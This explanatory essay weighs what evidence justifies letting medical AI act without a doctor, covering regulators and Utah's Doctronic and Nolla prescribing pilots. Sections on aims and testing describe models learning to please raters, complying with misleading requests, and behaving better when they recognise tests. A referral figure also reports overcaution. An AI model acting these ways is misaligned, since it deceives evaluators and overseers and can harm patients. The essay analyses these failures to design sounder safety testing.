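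In a medical example published in 2025, Anthropic researchers told one of the company's models about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to look for. The model suggested disturbed vision, a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The model hadn't named the disease, but the researchers found activity associated with it inside the network. When they suppressed that activity, the model suggested a symptom of a different condition. This is good evidence that an internal diagnosis influenced the answer. But this was a single constructed case, and the researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

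A hospital could use a mature version of this method to find out whether a system that reads chest X-rays is responding to the lungs or to the label of the hospital that took the picture. But finding one cause of an answer doesn't rule out others. If a system diagnoses diseases that medicine hasn't discovered, the pattern it relies on may not match any concept doctors have. Researchers could show that the pattern affects the answer without being able to explain what it means.

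### Whose aims does the system serve?

A recommendation can reflect somebody's values without showing it. Véliz and colleagues imagine an opaque system recommending chemotherapy. Neither the doctor nor the patient can tell how it weighed pain against a longer life, so the patient may agree to treatment that conflicts with her priorities. Durán and Jongsma reply that the real problem is a lack of choice. If the system lists several suitable treatments with their risks, the patient can choose among them even if nobody understands how it made the list.

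That solves much of the problem, but the system still decides what to leave off the list and what to put first. The patient could test this without access to the inside of the system, by changing her stated preferences. If she says that avoiding nausea matters more than a few extra weeks of life, and the order stays the same, the list may not reflect her values.

Training can also produce aims that nobody chose. Developers usually can't reward a system for making patients healthier, because health takes too long to measure, so they reward something they can measure sooner, such as the approval of the people who read its answers. Suppose 100 patients with colds consult a system, and 60 of them want antibiotics, which won't help. Patients who get what they want give it five stars, and the others give it three. A system that refuses antibiotics to everyone will average 3.8 stars, and one that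 gives them to everyone who asks will average five. A system trained on these ratings will learn to prescribe antibiotics for colds.

Doctors' ratings are a better target, but they have a similar weakness. A doctor won't reward a correct answer that looks wrong, and may reward a wrong one that is confident and well written. This gets worse as the system improves, because it gives more answers that the doctor can't judge. Training then favours whatever persuades the doctor. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the developer keeps the versions that score well.

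There is some evidence of this kind of agreeableness in medicine. In 2025, Shan Chen, Danielle Bitterman and colleagues asked several LLMs to write messages, such as one telling people to stop taking Tylenol because of new side effects and take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is acetaminophen, and the models could match such names correctly, but most of them usually wrote the message. That shows a tendency to do what the user asks, though not that the models were seeking a high score. The safety loop that Ghafoor and colleagues tested comes closer to score-seeking, because answers that avoided medicine altogether could get better marks.

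A hospital can test for agreeableness without looking inside the system. It could present the same case several times, changing only what the patient or doctor appears to want. If the system recommends a scan when the doctor seems worried but not when the doctor seems doubtful, the doctor's attitude is affecting the recommendation. Some of that influence may be sensible, since an experienced doctor's worry is evidence. The clearest tests therefore use a preference that has no bearing on the illness, such as a patient's wish for a drug they have read about.

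### Behaving differently in a test

Every calculation of how many test cases a hospital needs assumes that the system treats test cases like real ones. It may not if it can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that models in non-medical tests sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and misbehaved less often when they wrote this. Training intended to reduce the misbehaviour also made such remarks more common, so some of the apparent improvement may have occurred because the models recognised the tests.

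Test cases are often easy to tell apart from real patient records. A written case is tidy, contains few irrelevant details and ends with a question, while a real record is full of abbreviations and copied notes, and has results missing. A system could treat the two differently without any intent to deceive. For example, training on exam questions might teach it that a written case always contains an important disease, so it might look harder for one there than in a hospital record.

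Even a small difference in behaviour could invalidate a large test. Suppose a system makes a serious error in one in 1,000 real cases, but in only one in 100,000 cases that it identifies as tests. A hospital wants to show that the serious error rate is below one in 10,000, so it runs 30,000 test cases and accepts the system if there are no serious errors.

| Share of test cases the system identifies | Serious errors expected in the test | Chance of passing |
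|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 3.3 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 55% |
| All | 0.3 | 74% |

The system's true error rate is ten times the limit in every row. Running more cases of the same kind would help only a little if the system identified nearly all of them. If it identified all of them, it would still have a 37% chance of passing with 100,000 cases.

The argument that tested accuracy is enough is weaker for a clinical system than for aspirin, because the system might behave differently when it is in a trial. Testing it in ordinary use, on real patients, is clearly better than relying on written cases. But a trial may still differ from later practice in ways a system could detect, such as a consent form in the record or a researcher's name on the order. And if the first trustworthy test is on patients, the hospital would discover that a system is dangerous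 only after it had harmed some of them.

A hospital could get some warning by giving the system the same cases in two forms. It would take 1,000 past patients' records and rewrite a copy of each as an exam question with the same facts. Suppose the system gives dangerous advice in response to only the original record in 15 cases and only the exam version in three. If the form made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur in fewer than one in 100 such tests. The cause might be evaluation awareness, or real records might simply be harder to read, but either way the hospital would know that the exam results overstated the system's safety.

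## What evidence is accepted today for letting AI act alone?

Authorities have let AI act alone on a few narrow medical tasks, but they have asked for very different evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted a trial against an independent reference standard before software could screen eyes without a doctor. Utah let a company start using AI to renew prescriptions based on little more than the company's own study, on condition that doctors approved the renewals for the first 250 patients.

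### Devices with one job

In April 2018, the eye software IDx-DR became the first device the FDA authorised to make screening decisions without a doctor. The main evidence was a trial of 900 patients, for which the researchers had set minimum results in advance. The FDA restricted the software to adults with no known eye damage, photographed with one model of camera, and excluded pregnant patients, whose eyes can get worse very quickly. These restrictions meant the developer needed evidence for fewer kinds of patients, which is partly why a fairly small trial could be enough.

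Under a 2022 law, a developer can also send the FDA a plan for future updates when it submits a device. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks the developer to list the changes it intends to make, explain how it will test each one and assess the risks. If a change passes its tests, the developer can release it without a new application. This works well for retraining an eye program on more photographs, but less well for LLMs, because developers can rarely list beforehand everything a new version will do differently. A medical company that builds on somebody else's model also may not control when that model changes.

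Much clinical software never goes through this process. A 2016 law exempts some programs that advise health professionals, provided the programs don't analyse medical images and the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA loosened its guidance on these programs in January 2026. The exemption relies on a doctor to check the program's advice, though doctors often miss errors. A system that acts alone has no such check, so it can't use the exemption. It is unclear what evidence the FDA would require for a general LLM doctor. Its outside advisers discussed generative AI in public in November 2024 and November 2025 but didn't set a standard of evidence.

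The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research for the US government, hopes to win FDA authorisation for a much broader system. Its ADVOCATE programme, announced in January 2026, is meant to produce AI agents that care for people with heart disease around the clock, and a second AI that supervises them. The supervising AI's attention wouldn't lapse as a person's might, but it may miss the agents' mistakes if both are built on similar LLMs.

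In the European Union, an independent body must assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it can be sold. The rules don't forbid software from acting alone. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as keeping logs and letting a person oversee and stop the system, though a person doesn't have to approve each decision. Legislators have postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

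### Prescription renewals in Utah

American states regulate the practice of medicine and the FDA regulates devices, so it isn't obvious who should regulate a device that practises medicine. Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run supervised experiments. The office can relax a rule for one product for a limited time, but only with the agency that regulates the field, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. State and federal law don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements anyway, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

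The first medical product was software from Doctronic, a telehealth company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out its terms. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that carries American prescription records. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new symptoms and blood tests. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

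Doctronic described routine renewals as lower-risk encounters, which is fair for many of the 192 drugs on the original list, such as vitamin E and a laxative. But the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

The company's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, whose authors included both of the company's founders. The software's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. When experts reviewed cases where the diagnoses differed, they judged the software better in 36.1%. The bigger problem is that urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription, which requires deciding whether somebody who has taken a drug for years should keep taking it. These figures don't show how often the software would renew a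 blood thinner for a patient whose kidneys had begun to fail.

Utah planned to make up for this by reducing supervision in stages. It later used a similar plan for Nolla Health, whose app scans a patient's face and prescribes acne treatments. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes Nolla's stages.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
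| What the AI may prescribe | Renewals from a list of 192 drugs | Eight acne medicines applied to the skin |
| A doctor approves each prescription first | 250 patients | 100 patients |
| The AI acts, and a doctor reviews every case later | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| The AI acts, and a doctor reviews a sample each month | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |

By the rule of three, finding no serious errors in 100 patients shows only that the error rate is probably below 3%. That may be acceptable for creams whose usual side effects are redness and peeling. With no serious errors in Doctronic's first 250 patients, the bound would be 1.2%, which is far too high for blood thinners. If each patient renewed one drug, there would be an average of about 1.3 patients per drug, so doctors might approve no renewals at all for some drugs before the software began to renew them alone. The agreement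 counts 250 patients in total, although Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would be much better.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, including how often the AI approves a renewal, how often doctors agree and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. It sets no figure that the software has to reach. The state can cancel the agreement at any time for any reason, but the agreement doesn't define in advance what would count as failure.

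### What the pilot has found

About three months after the launch, officials had no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its doctors and software disagreed, and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the software found some vulnerabilities. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them for later stages.

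TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. At these rates, for every 1,000 requests, doctors would question about 65 of the 720 recommended renewals and consider about 87 of the 280 referrals overcautious.

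A second doctor looked at the questioned renewals. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This measure is lenient because it counts a renewal as appropriate even if one doctor disagreed. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they worked from information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the reviewers wouldn't know about them. The state has begun an independent review.

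Doctors were still approving every renewal when these results came out, although news reports often described the software as renewing prescriptions autonomously. The results therefore can't show what happens without that supervision.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a doctor was reviewing every decision. That is a reasonable defence of the first stage, but it doesn't justify moving to the second. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Utah kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list.

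Officials can fairly reply that ordinary renewals are often careless. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) similarly considers whether the software should need access to a patient's full medical record by looking at what information doctors normally have. This human baseline argument would be much stronger with a comparison group. The state could randomise patients to renew through the software or their usual clinic, then count hospital admissions in each group. The agreement's measures instead include patient satisfaction and the time taken to renew.

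The eye software and Doctronic's software have very different evidence for the five main claims in the safety case set out at the start.

| Claim | IDx-DR | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Competent for all its patients | Trial in ten clinics, with some groups excluded from use | Too few early patients to test each drug |
| Serious harm is rare | Missed one of 38 patients whose sight was in danger | No serious incidents reported in the first three months, under supervision |
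| Detects its own limits | Rejects photographs too poor to assess | Refers 28% of requests, but nobody has published how many more it should refer |
| Stable after updates | Major changes need FDA review or an agreed plan | The review stages don't restart when the model changes |
| Serves the patient | Fixed task leaves little room for other aims | The company charges $4 per renewal |

The evidence for IDx-DR is stronger than the evidence for Doctronic on every claim except perhaps the second, where both have little. Doctronic's fee is small, but it could give the company a reason to prefer software that approves renewals, so someone independent should check the approvals.

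### Moving up a level

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) matches tests to what a system is allowed to do. At L0 it explains medicine in general terms, such as what an MRI scan is. At L1 it extracts and combines information, for example by listing the medicines in a discharge note. At L2 it makes recommendations about a patient, and at L3 it plans and prepares actions, such as drafting an order for a doctor to sign. Higher levels keep the risks of lower ones and add their own, so an L3 system can invent facts, as an L0 system can, and can also use a tool wrongly.

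Under this scheme, licensing exams are evidence mainly for L0 and L1. For L2, testers also need to know how errors change as a system declines fewer cases. Even at the top level, a human reviews the system's actions, so the scheme doesn't cover autonomous use. Doctronic's first stage fits L3, but its later stages go beyond the scale.

Zabolotnii and colleagues propose measurements for deciding when to give a system more authority. These include the share of its outputs that reviewers change and the share of its referrals that needed a higher level of review. The closest figures from Utah are 9% and 69%, respectively. They also suggest measuring how often the system stays within its permitted actions, how complete its evidence trail is, and whether its results drift over time. They leave the acceptable values to later research, so a hospital would have to choose its own.

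Suppose a group of clinics has a system that prepares apixaban renewals for a doctor to approve, and wants to let it send them directly. The clinics define a serious error as a renewal that, in the opinion of two independent doctors, could have caused a major bleed or a stroke. These doctors see the full medical record, including kidney tests, but not the system's reasoning. The clinics want fewer than one serious error per 1,000 renewals, so they decide in advance to let the system send renewals directly if it makes at most two serious errors in 6,300 consecutive renewals that it would have sent. At least half of its referrals to a doctor must also be justified, because otherwise a system could pass by referring every difficult case.

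After promotion, doctors check 500 randomly chosen renewals each month. If they find two or more serious errors in a three-month period, the system goes back to needing approval for every renewal.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of promotion | Chance of going back within a given three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 39% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 44% |
| 1 in 200 | Practically zero | Over 99% |

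The monthly checks catch a system that has become much worse, but patients may be harmed first. If the clinics send 10,000 renewals a month and the serious error rate rises to one in 200, the system will make about 50 serious errors a month, while doctors find two or three in their sample. The clinics should also stop the system immediately after any death that a renewal may have caused, and have doctors approve every renewal again whenever the developer changes the model or the pharmacy records start arriving in a new format.

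This test needs about five times as many cases as the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two stages, even for one drug and a fairly modest limit. The reviews before promotion would still be feasible, taking about 1,050 hours in total if two doctors each spend five minutes per case.

### A licence for software

Some doctors think AI that does a clinician's work should be licensed as clinicians are. According to TechTarget, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania wants common standards for when AI is ready to practise. He points out that medicine standardised its training to protect patients from unproven practitioners. Under a licensing scheme, a system might first take an examination, then practise under supervision, and be allowed to do more as its record improved. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if both a state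 and the FDA had authorised it.

Supervised practice is the most valuable part of this because it produces evidence from real patients. Passing the examination is weaker evidence for an LLM than for a person. A student who passes has also spent years on wards, and can nearly always see that a patient looks grey or that a recorded weight of 176 kg must be a mistake. Examiners don't test these abilities because they can assume students have them, but an LLM can pass the same examination without them.

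Software can also change much faster than a doctor does, so its licence would have to cover a specific version or include rules for updates like the FDA's. But suspending that licence would stop every copy at once, while a licensing board has no equivalent way to stop a bad habit that thousands of doctors share.

Independent supervision also matters. Nolla met the licensing board before being approved, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its reviews. This clearly improves on Doctronic's arrangement, in which the company's own doctors judged its product. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two more pilots that Utah announced in October, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor exercises. HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval before reducing human oversight.

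### After release

The FDA generally gives manufacturers 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, and European manufacturers have 15 days for most serious incidents. Doctronic has to tell Utah about complaints, and about any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". But a patient who bleeds after a bad renewal will probably go to a hospital whose staff don't know about Doctronic, so the company may not learn of the harm. Utah could look for these cases itself by linking renewals to hospital records and comparing admissions among Doctronic's patients with those among similar patients who renewed elsewhere.

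Doctronic also has an LLM review every conversation for safety. But LLM judges often miss omissions, and failing to ask a needed question is one of the most likely ways for a renewal to go wrong.

Updates and new uses can escape this monitoring. The Stanford professor Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep" in a commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She uses the term for a company making significant changes to an accepted product with much less scrutiny than the product first faced. In the apixaban example, the company could add a second blood thinner without repeating the test.

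Mello also finds the Utah contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients, though it preserves patients' right to sue. The contract also protects doctors from professional discipline by the state if they merely lend their names to the AI's prescriptions and have no direct contact with the patient. Becker's reports that Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. This follows the American Medical Association's 2019 principle that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for their errors and insure against them. In the EU, new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026.

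Making the developer liable gives it a reason to prevent errors, but this works only for errors that somebody discovers. A patient whose prescription renewal should have prompted a kidney test may never find out that the test was missed, in which case the developer won't have to pay for the error or learn that it happened.

### One task at a time, or medicine as a whole?

Staged permission can justify trusting AI with a narrow task, if the stages are long enough. A general system would have to perform thousands of tasks, and nobody can run 6,300 cases for each. Success at some tasks might count as evidence about the others. Suppose regulators divided medicine into 1,000 tasks, chose 60 at random, and found that the system passed a thorough test of each. By the rule of three, they could be fairly confident that it would fail at fewer than 5% of all the tasks, but it could still fail at nearly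 50, and they wouldn't know which ones.

Companies chose to automate reading eye photographs, renewing prescriptions and prescribing acne creams early because these tasks are relatively safe and easy to define. Even a perfect record on them is weak evidence of how a system would manage septic shock.

Another approach is to test the system on every patient. After 100,000 patients without a serious error, its overall rate of serious errors is probably below one in 33,000. But a disease that affects one in 10,000 of those patients will have appeared only about ten times. Even if all ten cases went well, the system might still make a serious error in a quarter of such cases. The record would therefore justify trusting it with a typical patient, but much less so with someone who has a rare disease.

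Medicine handles a similar problem with doctors in two steps. An American medical licence is general, so a dermatologist may legally operate on a heart. Hospitals then decide which procedures each doctor may perform, and rely on doctors to refer patients whose problems are beyond their ability. A general permit for AI would likewise need separate tests for dangerous tasks and very strong evidence that the system recognises when to hand a patient over.

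Even narrow systems need that second ability. Doctronic's list includes albuterol, an inhaled asthma drug. A woman with asthma who has been breathless since yesterday might make a routine request for a new inhaler when she has a clot in her lung and needs an emergency department. The software asks about new symptoms and is supposed to refer her, so the safety of its inhaler renewals depends partly on how well it recognises a possible clot. The first 250 patients probably won't include anyone like her.
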